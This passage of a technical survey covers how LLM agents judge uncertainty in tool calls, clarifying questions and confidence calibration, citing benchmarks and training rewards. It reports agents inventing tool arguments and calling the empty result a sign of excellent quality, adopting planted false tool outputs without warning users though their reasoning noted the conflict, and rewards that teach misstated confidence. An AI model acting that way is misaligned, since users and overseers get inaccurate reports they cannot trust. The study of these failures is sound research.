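Suri and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so a second question about the date loses half a point, which usually rules it out. The first question about any parameter carries no penalty, however long the user takes to answer it. The formula therefore favours asking about everything at once and doesn't really measure the burden on the user.

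The agent stops asking when the best score falls below $\alpha \max_c \pi_c$, with $\alpha = 0.1$. In the example, that threshold is 0.025, so it asks. It also stops when one candidate's belief is high enough or it has used up its allowance of questions. Otherwise it uses the answer to remove impossible values, recomputes the beliefs and repeats the process. If the chosen call then fails, the agent can try to repair it or ask about the error. (The appendix advises raising $\alpha$ to get more questions, but under the rule as stated, a higher $\alpha$ makes the agent stop sooner.)

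If two calls differ only in the date filled in, SAGE-Agent assigns both a certainty of 1 and so equal beliefs, even if the model gives one date a much higher probability. It would not produce the 0.6 and 0.4 in the earlier example. SAGE-Agent also gives every right call the same reward and every wrong call zero, so a mistaken cancellation counts the same as a mistaken lookup.

### What ClarifyBench found

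To test the method, Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, a set of multi-turn tasks with 92 tools for documents, vehicles, stock trading, travel and files. It has 241 explicit, 213 ambiguous and 198 infeasible requests, which add up to 652, although the paper gives a total of 716. For the document tasks, they made ambiguous requests by hiding up to three arguments of a working call and having GPT-4o write requests without them. A human annotator then chose the best of five versions. The other ambiguous requests came from an existing benchmark, BFCL. Infeasible requests contain errors such as a page number beyond the end of the document.

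Another language model simulates the user. It has the right arguments for the current request but reveals only what the agent asks about. The main measure is coverage, the share of tool calls whose parameters match the reference.

The baselines all use ReAct, the standard agent design described earlier. One adds a tool for asking questions. ProCOT prompts the agent to look for ambiguities before it acts. Active Task Disambiguation generates possible solutions and uses entropy to choose which questions to ask. Domain-aware ReAct puts the permitted values of each parameter in the prompt. The table shows the results on ambiguous requests.

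| Method | Coverage, GPT-4o (%) | Questions per task | Coverage, Qwen2.5 14B (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with a question tool | 42.9 | 2.68 | 40.3 | 1.78 |
| ProCOT | 54.3 | 2.07 | 52.5 | 1.89 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6 | 3.42 | 43.0 | 2.45 |
| Domain-aware ReAct | 55.7 | 2.56 | 51.1 | 2.07 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7 | 1.39 | 54.6 | 1.41 |

Suri and colleagues report that SAGE-Agent raises coverage on ambiguous tasks by 7–39% and asks 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. The coverage figures are relative gains with GPT-4o, equivalent to 4.0 percentage points over the best baseline and 16.9 over the worst. With Qwen, the lead over the best baseline was 2.1 points. The 2.7-fold reduction in questions was on explicit requests, and the largest reduction on ambiguous requests was about 2.5-fold.

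The reduction in questions is more convincing than the gain in coverage. Each coverage figure has a reported spread of over 20 points. If this is variation across tasks, the lead over the best baseline is less than two standard errors with GPT-4o and less than one with Qwen. A task-by-task comparison might be more precise. Part of the reduction in questions comes from the repetition penalty. In a smaller test, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 cut questions on ambiguous requests by 18% with little effect on coverage.

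SAGE-Agent asked about one question per task even when the request was explicit. One reason could be that it treats all possible values of a blank parameter as equally likely. If nine in ten customers fly economy, asking about class is much less useful than the method estimates.

### Certainty as a training signal

Suri and colleagues also used the certainty score to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on When2Call, the four-action benchmark described earlier. They multiplied the reward for choosing the right action by

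$$\mathrm{Cert} = \begin{cases} \max_c \pi_c & \text{for a tool call} \\ 1 - \max_c \pi_c & \text{for a question} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that correctly decides to ask earns nearly full reward if the missing value is free text, but only half if it is a yes-or-no setting.

| Accuracy with direct prompting (%) | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5 | 36.7 |
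| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.0 | 45.1 |
| With certainty weighting | 65.2 | 62.9 |

The paper's abstract compares the first and last rows. For the smaller model, ordinary training accounts for 18.5 of the 28.7 points gained. The weighting added 10.2 points for that model and 17.8 for the larger one, using the best of three training runs in each case. The result also depends on how the models are tested. When Suri and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of the possible responses, the weighted models scored about two points lower than those with ordinary training.

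### Training a model to ask informative questions

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate model, the clarifier, to ask questions on the agent's behalf. Their target is the expected information gain, or how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. For a goal $G$, question $Q$, answer $A$ and conversation so far $x$, it is

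$$I(G;A \mid Q,x) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[H(G \mid x) - H(G \mid x,Q,A)\bigr]$$

A question that settles which Friday the customer means has an expected gain of 0.97 bits. For open-ended goals, nobody can compute this directly, because it would require a sum over every possible goal and answer. During training, however, Deng and colleagues know the true goal $G^*$, written as a text of $L$ tokens. They measure how much likelier the model finds that text after the answer:

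$$R = \frac{1}{L}\log P(G^* \mid x,Q,A) - \frac{1}{L}\log P(G^* \mid x)$$

If the average log-probability per token rises from −1.5 to −1.2, the reward is 0.3. Asking no question gives a reward of zero, and a question that only adds distracting text can give a negative reward. The simulated user gives details only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the clarifier could get rewards by asking vague ones.

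Deng and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights on retail tasks from *τ-bench*. They tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with five agents. The table gives the average of the retail and airline success rates.

| Agent | No clarifier (%) | Untrained Qwen3-8B clarifier (%) | Trained 1.7B clarifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4 | 11.9 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7 | 15.9 | 21.2 |
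| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 39.7 |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0 | 13.5 | 16.5 |

The reported average success rate rises from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 0.3 extra steps per task. But the five figures in the last column average 27.0%, which makes the gain 3.4 points instead of 3.7. The average also gives the airline tasks as a group the same weight as the retail tasks, which are more numerous and where success rose by only 1.4 points. If every task counts equally, the gain is about 2.6 points.

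The information-gain term mattered. With the Qwen3-8B agent, success fell to 12.8% when the clarifier was rewarded only for the likelihood of the goal after the answer, without subtracting the likelihood before it. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the trained clarifier succeeded no more often than the untrained one, but it asked fewer questions, 0.7 per task instead of 2.7.

Missing information wasn't the main problem for the weakest agents. When Deng and colleagues gave the Qwen3-8B agent the user's full intent from the start, its success rate rose only from 15.4% to 18.0%. Even perfect clarifying questions could therefore do little for such an agent. Today's strongest agents may gain more, since they can make better use of the answers.

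The clarifier also runs only after a tool call has returned a result. This is fine for a failed lookup, but too late to prevent a mistaken `cancel_reservation`.

### Why an informative question can be worthless

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking the user about her arrival deadline can help the agent choose, but asking which airline she prefers can't, even though it may reveal a lot about her.

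Suppose she is equally likely to prefer any of four airlines, and her deadline favours one flight with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. Asking about her airline gains 2 bits of information, and asking about her deadline gains 0.97 bits. With the same rewards as before, asking about the airline does not raise the expected reward, while asking about the deadline raises it by 0.8, before subtracting any penalty for asking.

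The rankings can also differ because some mistakes matter more than others. If a customer is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, asking gains one bit of information, but if the wrong seat lowers the outcome's value by only 0.1, the answer is worth just 0.05. If the agent is 90% sure of her travel date, asking about it gains only 0.47 bits, but a wrong date lowers the value from +1 to −1, so that answer is worth 0.2, four times as much. *CLAIM* (2026) also selects questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, but it is for open-domain questions, where there may be no consequential action to consider. An agent that can make payments needs to take the stakes into account.

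CLEAT estimates the value of a question from what the agent does with the answer. In training, it starts from one point in a conversation and runs the agent several times with the question and several times without it, keeping the user's hidden goal the same. The question's value is the difference in average outcome. The value can be negative if the agent misuses the answer, and it is near zero if the agent would have asked anyway. With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings tested, and its largest gain over the best alternative was 13.2 points, on a travel task.

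Sometimes it is better for an agent to act first and let the user object. REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), includes this option. In the two-date example, suppose correcting a wrong booking reduces the value of the outcome by $k$ and asking reduces it by $c$. Acting first is then worth $1 - 0.4k$ on average, and asking first is worth $1 - c$. If $k$ is 0.2 because the customer can change a provisional booking, acting first loses 0.08 on average, which is better than losing 0.1 by asking. If the ticket is non-refundable, asking first is almost certainly better.

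On a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning agents generally asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort, so extra reasoning doesn't seem to replace calculating how useful a question would be.

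### Where the measures break down

SAGE-Agent can't list the possible values of a free-text field, so it gives every blank one a certainty of 0.0001, whether the field is a passport number or an optional note. Under its formulas, if there is only one candidate call, dividing by the total gives that call a belief of 1 even when its passport number is blank. Asking for the number then has an EVPI of zero, because there are no other candidates to rule out. The system does ask questions in practice, so the implementation presumably handles this case differently.

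SAGE-Agent can also undervalue a question when parameters depend on each other, because it multiplies their certainties as if they were independent. Suppose the 6 November flight leaves only from JFK and the 13 November flight only from Newark. If the candidate list includes all four combinations of date and airport, each gets a belief of 0.25, and asking about the date has an EVPI of 0.25. But only two bookings are possible, and the date determines which one is right, so the EVPI should be 0.5. The method can rule out the impossible airport once the customer gives the date, but that is too late to correct the question's value. A candidate list with only the two valid combinations would avoid the error.

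Users can also answer wrongly. If the customer names the right Friday 90% of the time, the agent will book correctly 90% of the time after asking. That is worth 0.8 instead of 1, so the value of the question falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If she is right only 60% of the time, the question has no value, because the agent's own guess is equally good. Wrong answers are a particular problem for SAGE-Agent, because it removes every value that conflicts with the reply, including the right one. ClarifyBench doesn't test this, because its simulated user knows the right arguments. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real users may give noisy or incomplete answers.

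The most serious limit on measuring uncertainty about arguments is that a model can invent them confidently. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a user asked a factory agent built on Qwen3-32B about defects at a bonding station. The agent made up a plausible station identifier, which matched no records in the database. It took this to mean that there had been no defects and reported that quality was excellent. Across 72 calls to tools that accepted any text, the model invented 43% of the identifiers.

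SAGE-Agent would give such an identifier a certainty of 1, since the field isn't blank. Repeated sampling would reveal the problem only if the model invented different identifiers on different runs. Limiting the tool to a list of valid identifiers would have blocked this call, but it wouldn't stop the agent from choosing a real identifier for the wrong station.

Checking where a value came from can reveal a fabricated argument even when the agent shows no uncertainty. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, counts an argument as fabricated if it can't be traced to any source, such as the user's words, an earlier tool result or simple arithmetic on known values. It gives a lower rating when the fabricated value goes to a tool that changes records than when it causes a harmless failed search. This check would catch the invented station identifier and the assumption that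 the user meant Apple. It would not catch an agent that copies HKEG34 from the customer's list of bookings when she meant AIXC49, because the wrong code can be traced to that list.

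## How sure should an agent be after reading a tool's output?

An agent can call the right tool with the right arguments and still give a wrong answer. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent whether insurance covers her trip on 6 November, and the agent looks up her booking. The record may be wrong (tool noise), or the agent may misread it (an interpretation error).

| | The agent reads the record correctly | The agent misreads the record |
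|---|---|---|
| The record is right | Right answer | The policy ended on 3 November, but the agent tells her she's covered |
| The record is out of date | The agent repeats outdated information | Usually a wrong answer, occasionally a right one by luck |

The agent's chance of being right combines both risks:

$$P(\text{right}) = \rho\,p_1 + (1-\rho)\,p_0$$

Here $\rho$ is the chance that the output is right, $p_1$ is the chance that the agent answers correctly after a right output, and $p_0$ is the chance that it answers correctly after a wrong one. If these are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.1, the agent should be 94% sure of its answer. If $\rho$ drops to 0.7, it should be 72% sure, even though each output looks as clear as before. An agent that judges only by how clear the output is will state 98% in both cases.

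Researchers can estimate $p_1$ by giving agents correct outputs, and $p_0$ by planting errors. To estimate $\rho$, someone has to check the tool itself.

### Misreading a correct output

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) measured something very close to $p_1$. The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions using a water chemistry simulator. The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could re-run all 11,007 calls to it. For the questions with numerical answers, they checked whether each agent's simulation had printed the right value, whether the agent had seen it, and whether the agent had answered with it.

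The agent received the simulator's report either in full or as a table of contents with sections it could open. It could also ask the simulator for a second file that gave the same results to more digits. When given the table of contents, the three GPT models didn't open the report in 42% to 60% of runs and mostly read the second file instead. In one run, this file gave a pH of 2.75065. The correct option was 2.751, but GPT-5.1 truncated the value instead of rounding it and chose 2.750.

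| Model and form of the report | Simulation printed the right value (%) | Agent saw it, if printed (%) | Agent answered with it, if seen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, full report | 65.0 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.2, contents | 62.5 | 90.7 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.2, contents, told to use the report | 63.1 | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, full report | 73.7 | 96.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.4, contents | 80.0 | 91.2 | 89.0 |
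| Claude Sonnet 4.6, contents | 86.9 | 98.9 | 98.0 |

The last column estimates $p_1$. The estimate depended on both the model and how the software delivered the output. In runs where rounding gave the right option and cutting off digits gave a wrong one, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong one 26 times out of 35, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so once in 35. Telling GPT-5.2 to round correctly didn't help, but telling it to answer from the report did.

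The options often differed only in the last digit, so the test penalised slips that would usually be harmless. Even so, adding the table of contents hardly changed GPT-5.4's overall accuracy, because its simulations produced the right value more often but it read the output less accurately.

### Combining the tool's uncertainty with the model's

*Tools in the Loop*, which assumes that the tool's entropy is known, models a request $x$, a call $a$, an output $o$ and a final answer $y$:

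$$p(y,o,a \mid x) = p(a \mid x)\;p(o \mid a)\;p(y \mid o,x)$$

The last factor assumes that the answer depends on the call only through the output. The assumption could fail if a lookup returned "insured: yes" without a booking code, because the agent would have to check its own call to see whose insurance it was.

Under this model, the entropy of the answer is

$$H(y \mid x) = H(y \mid o,x) + H(o \mid a) + H(a \mid x) - H(o \mid x,a,y) - H(a \mid x,y)$$

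The first three terms measure the uncertainty about what the agent will conclude from the output, what the tool will return, and what call the agent will make. The last two subtract any uncertainty that makes no difference to the answer. Suppose an agent has to say whether a ticket is refundable, and the tool returns one of four fare classes with equal probability. Two are refundable and two are not, and the agent always reads them correctly. The output has 2 bits of entropy, but knowing only whether the ticket is refundable leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the fare class, so the entropy of the answer is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

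To extend semantic entropy to tools, the method replaces $y$ with its meaning group $C$. The subtracted terms remain a problem, because computing them exactly would require a sum over every possible call. The method's "strong tool approximation" (STA) drops them, along with the entropy of the call:

$$\mathrm{STA}(x) = H(C \mid o,x) + H(o \mid a)$$

This approximation is reasonable only if the output and the answer nearly determine each other and the answer adds little to what the request already reveals about the call. The fare example fails the first condition, so the approximation gives 2 bits instead of 1.

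The tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For the IRIS and PIMA tests, GPT-4o turned synthetic flower measurements and patient data into questions whose answers depended on a classifier's prediction, such as which of two collectors would want a flower. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the tool retrieved a Wikipedia passage. The tool's entropy came from the similarity scores of the five closest passages. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether an answer was right, averaged over the three models.

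| Test | Semantic entropy of the answer | Entropy of the tool | Both added together (STA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| PIMA | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| BoolQ | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Most of the useful information came from the tool. Adding the answer's entropy helped in every row, but the gain on PIMA came almost entirely from Llama 3 8B, whose AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.79, while the other two models gained about 0.01 or less. With 120 test questions in IRIS and PIMA, the standard error of each model's AUROC is probably around 0.04.

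The design of the first two tests also made the tool's entropy unusually informative. The "classifier" was a lookup table that chose a class at random for half the questions and gave the right class a high probability for the other half, so it was almost never confidently wrong. If a model had repeated the tool's class on IRIS, and the confident half had always been right, the tool's entropy alone would have had an AUROC of about 0.875. By contrast, if an agent correctly read a stale booking record, both entropies would be close to zero.

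Even when a tool reports its uncertainty, the agent may ignore it. In *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026), agents used a trained classifier to sort papers in a citation network into subject categories. The classifier returned a category with a confidence, and a separate call gave an anomaly score meant to flag likely mistakes. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer as the classifier 98% to 99% of the time, although the classifier was right only 30% to 71% of the time, depending on the group of papers. In 83% of cases, the agent made a single call and did not request the anomaly score.

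Deferring to the classifier was better than using no tool, since the agent was right only 16% to 42% of the time on its own. But when most of a paper's neighbours in the network shared its category, an agent that looked up their categories was right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the classifier. Larger models agreed with the classifier more often. Agreement averaged 60% for the model with 1.5 billion weights and 97% or more for those with 3 and 7 billion. It may be safer for a developer to combine the two uncertainties in software than to rely on the agent to do it.

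### How often agents accept planted errors

*Tools Fail* (2024), an early experiment, gave models a broken calculator that returned false results without an error message. The models relied on it too much, though warnings in the prompt helped them catch mistakes.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) report the most informative recent test in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They let 14 models call a search engine, a sub-agent that summarised documents, or a code executor, then changed the relevant part of the tool's output. The adoption rate is the share of runs where the agent used the false content in its final answer. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

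| Tool and planted error | Adoption rate (%) | Override rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search: a plausible wrong answer | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Search: the answer to an unrelated question | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Sub-agent: a false main claim | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code: a number off by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| Code: a number off by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5 | 22.7 |

All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading a corrupted search result. Half the corrupted numbers had the wrong sign, which should have made them easier to catch.

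Most of the 14 models were small or medium-sized. On a subset of 90 search questions, Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, which are stronger but no longer the newest. Their adoption rates were 49% to 59%, and their override rates were 33% to 40%. The samples were small. Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for instance, had a 95% interval of 14% to 55%.

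Accepting a planted error isn't always bad judgement. Suppose the agent is 90% sure from memory that a fare is refundable, but the record shows that it isn't, and such records are right 95% of the time whatever the fare. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the record is right is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.68$$

The agent should accept the record, but with 68% confidence instead of 95%. The override rate counts cases where the model's memory happened to be right, which the model had no way to determine at the time. That excuses agents that gave a plausible date or name, but not those that gave "11" as the name of the German chancellor, one of the unrelated answers in the test.

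The agents' failure to warn users is harder to defend, because they had often detected a problem. Only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning, or 1.5% excluding one model, Muse Glimmer. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false code result, their final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and the correct value in 73% and 64%. Yang and colleagues also trained linear probes on three open models' activations, recorded just after the first code result. The probes distinguished true results from corrupted ones with an AUROC of at least 0.993, although real faults may be harder to detect this way than these artificial ones.

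Telling agents how reliable a source was had little effect. Across six models, agents adopted false search results an average of 75.4% of the time with no label, 74.9% with a "High" reliability label and 70.3% with a "Low" one. Prompting them to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the rate for search to 70.0% and the rate for code from 40.2% to 30.4%, and barely reduced accuracy when the tools worked.

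### Visible and invisible failures

Agents are much more likely to notice a fault when it comes with an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and introduced one fault per run. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. Others silently changed the returned value, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a silent one. They also did so in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked properly.

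That last figure limits how useful an agent's complaints are as an alarm. If one output in a hundred is silently wrong, only about 2% of the complaints will be about wrong outputs. A prompt asking agents to check each result didn't help the two models Kraishan tried it on. Reasoning models reported problems 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. The gap may partly be a difference in reporting, because Kraishan counted an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it as not having noticed. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents with 12 types of fault and also found that in most failures, the agent confidently used an incorrect output without mentioning a problem.

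Persistently false outputs can leave an agent worse off than no information. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept the agent's instructions and available actions the same and changed only what its searches returned. They tested the agent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and scored its answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer.

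| Model | True search results | No information | False search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |

By these figures, Qwen does better with search than with no information only if more than 44% of runs return true results, assuming each run's results are either all true or all false. The threshold for GPT-4o is 79%, because it does better without search and false results can therefore lower its performance more. Both models are old, and today's stronger models may need an even more reliable tool or may be better at rejecting false results.

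An early misleading result did much less damage when the agent could get accurate results later. Qwen scored 39.1 in that setting. An agent that has one surprising record should therefore check a second source, if one is available, before it answers.

### Confidence after searching and after running code

These experiments recorded agents' answers but not their stated confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, in three set-ups. The model had no tool, was prompted to use one, or was trained to use one by reinforcement learning. The table shows its average confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three set-ups, so that differences in accuracy don't affect the comparison. NQ and HotpotQA are question-answering sets, and the other tests are in mathematics.

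| Test | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Agents became more confident in wrong answers when they used search, and less confident when they used code. Xuan and colleagues call search an evidence tool because it returns information that may be noisy or irrelevant, and they call a code interpreter a verification tool because it gives deterministic feedback. They suggest that code often fails visibly, with an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, which the agent mistakes for support. Kraishan's results fit that explanation. But Yang and colleagues found that agents also accepted about a third of silently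 corrupted code results, so a verification tool probably restrains confidence only when its failures are visible.

A confidence of 0.89 in wrong answers is still severe overconfidence. On AIME 2024, the trained agent was right 18% of the time, but its confidence on the shared wrong answers averaged 0.868.

The contrast has other possible causes. Xuan and colleagues tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the subject may matter as much as the tool. The first and last set-ups differ in training as well as tool use. On NQ, adding search by prompt raised confidence by 0.022, and training raised it by another 0.047. Prompting the model to use code lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 48.6%, so some of the drop in confidence may have come from difficulty using the tool. The measure also doesn't separate tool noise from misreading. An agent could be 95%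 sure of a wrong answer because it believed a page that was wrong or misread one that was accurate.

### What the training reward encourages

Xuan and colleagues then trained agents to state better confidence, a method they call Calibration Agentic RL. The agent gives a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with its final answer. Their preferred reward, the margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR), is

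$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive. A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0.

To see what confidence this encourages, suppose the answer is right with probability $p$. The expected reward is

$$E(q) = p\bigl[1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr)\bigr] - (1-p)\,\beta_2\,q^2$$

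Its derivative is $2p\beta_1(1-q) - 2(1-p)\beta_2 q$. Setting this to zero gives

$$q^* = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2 (1-p)}$$

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $q^*$ equals $p$ only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. An agent that is right 60% of the time earns most by stating 33% if $\beta_2$ is three times $\beta_1$, and by stating 82% if $\beta_1$ is three times $\beta_2$. Unequal coefficients therefore train the agent to misreport its chance of being right.

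When both of its coefficients equal $\beta$, MSCR is a scaled version of a simpler reward that Xuan and colleagues also tested. The simpler reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts $\lambda$ times the answer's Brier score. MSCR equals this reward multiplied by $1+\beta$, with $\lambda = \beta/(1+\beta)$. If both coefficients are 0.5, for example, $\lambda$ is $1/3$ and the multiplier is 1.5. The multiplier should matter little because the training method compares responses to the same question.

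The choice of $\lambda$ matters more. With $\lambda = 1$, an agent that states its true chance $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the reward, compared with about 0.08 when $\lambda = 1/3$, so the agent has little incentive to improve on hard questions. This may be why the 3-billion-weight model's accuracy on NQ was 22.3% with $\lambda = 1$, against 43.1% after ordinary search training. Judged only by its ECE of 0.091 and AUROC of 0.941, the model trained with $\lambda = 1$ would look excellent.

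MSCR avoided this loss. Each pair in the table lists the figure for ordinary search training first, then the figure for MSCR. SimpleQA-verified is a set of factual questions that neither version was trained on.

| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ | 43.1 → 45.5 | 0.528 → 0.303 | 0.600 → 0.699 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SimpleQA-verified | 34.8 → 36.6 | 0.610 → 0.192 | 0.702 → 0.763 |
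| Qwen2.5 7B, NQ | 61.1 → 69.3 | 0.363 → 0.238 | 0.563 → 0.637 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SimpleQA-verified | 40.7 → 40.9 | 0.441 → 0.150 | 0.776 → 0.837 |
| Qwen3 4B, NQ | 45.7 → 45.5 | 0.452 → 0.272 | 0.634 → 0.724 |
| Qwen3 4B, SimpleQA-verified | 42.2 → 41.8 | 0.287 → 0.106 | 0.874 → 0.929 |

The rise in AUROC is the more interesting result, because just lowering every confidence score would not have produced it. Xuan and colleagues also compared MSCR with temperature scaling, which softens a model's confidence after training. Temperature scaling reduced ECE much less than MSCR did, but it was a weak baseline because they fixed its strength in advance instead of fitting it to data.

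The trained agents may not have learned to state finely graded probabilities. In six of the nine combinations of model and test, including HotpotQA, the ECE and Brier score after MSCR differed by no more than 0.003. The two are equal when a model states only 0% or 100%, so many of the agents' confidences were probably close to those extremes. The formula for $q^*$ gives the best possible response to the reward, which training may not reach.

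Xuan and colleagues trained the search agents with a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018, but report that they were also better calibrated than the ordinary agents when using live web search, with accuracy within one percentage point. For code, the researchers trained a separate 3-billion-weight agent with the same reward. Its ECE on MATH-500 was 0.057, compared with 0.151 after ordinary training. On the much harder AIME problems, its ECE was 0.573 compared with 0.692 for 2024, and 0.519 compared with 0.687 for 2025, so the agent was still badly overconfident on the problems it most often got wrong.

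## How does stability within a step differ from stability across a run?

An agent can be steady within each step but erratic across a run, or the reverse. Micro-level stability is how steady the model's token probabilities are within a single step. Macro-level stability is how steadily its confidence develops from step to step. Both describe a single run. Run-to-run consistency is how similarly the agent behaves when it repeats the same task, so measuring it takes at least two runs.

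"Micro" and "macro" are scales, and a developer can examine the choice of tool, the arguments or the interpretation of an output at either one. The table gives examples from an agent that handles cancellations.

| | Within one step | Across the steps of one run | Across repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool | One token of `cancel_reservation` has a probability of 0.6 and the others have 0.99 | The average token probability of the tool name falls from 0.99 in the first call to 0.7 in the third | Seven runs in ten cancel the booking and three change it |
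| Arguments | One token of HKEG34 has a much lower probability than the rest | The probability of HKEG34 rises after each lookup | Seven runs cancel HKEG34 and three cancel AIXC49 |
| Interpretation | "Covered" has a low probability in an otherwise confident sentence | The probability of "covered" falls after the agent reads when the policy ends | Seven runs tell the customer she's insured and three tell her she isn't |

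Stability within a step can differ from stability across runs. An agent that settles on a tool while it reasons may write the tool's name with near certainty, yet choose a different tool in the next run. In the sculpture request, by contrast, all ten samples contained the same invented parameter even though its token probability was relatively low.

### Turning one run into 48 numbers

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) combine stability within a step and stability across a run in a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). It reduces the token probabilities of a finished run to 48 features, then uses those features to estimate the probability that the run succeeded.

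| Group | Features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | How confidence changes, mostly from step to step |
| Position | 14 | Confidence in the first and last steps |
| Stability | 10 | How much confidence varies within steps |
| Structure | 5 | The number of steps and of tokens per step |

One Stability feature is the average volatility. If the tokens in step $t$ have confidences with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and the run has $S$ steps, it is

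$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\frac{\sigma_t}{\mu_t}$$

One Dynamics feature is the change in confidence from the first step to the last:

$$\Delta = x_S - x_1$$

Here $x_t$ is the probability of the most likely token, averaged over the positions in step $t$. The next table applies both formulas to two invented runs. Each run has three steps of four tokens, and the model always writes the most likely token.

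| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average volatility | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.96, 0.94, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.66, 0.64, 0.66, 0.64 | 0.01 | −0.30 |
| Run B | 0.99, 0.61, 0.99, 0.61 | 0.99, 0.61, 0.99, 0.61 | 0.99, 0.61, 0.99, 0.61 | 0.24 | 0 |

In run A, confidence is steady within each step but falls over the course of the run. In run B, confidence fluctuates within every step, but its average stays the same from one step to the next. The average over all tokens is 0.80 in both runs, so a score based on that average can't distinguish them.

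Neither feature shows which part of the call is uncertain, because HTC pools all the tokens in a step. The low values in Run B could come from booking codes or from harmless choices between two wordings. A developer could compute the same volatility separately for tool names and arguments, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try this.

The four groups also don't match the two scales exactly. Four of the Dynamics features compare neighbouring tokens within a step, and half of the Stability features measure how a within-step quantity varies across steps. By the published definitions, four pairs of features are the same quantity under two names, which leaves 44 distinct features.

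HTC computes a feature called "attention entropy" by rescaling the confidences in a step to sum to one and taking their entropy, as Han and colleagues did for longer answers. Despite its name, the feature is unrelated to the model's attention mechanism. If the confidences are probabilities, it has the same flaw of depending mostly on how long the step is. Even so, its average over the run was among the five most important features in 15 of 40 fitted models, more often than any other feature.

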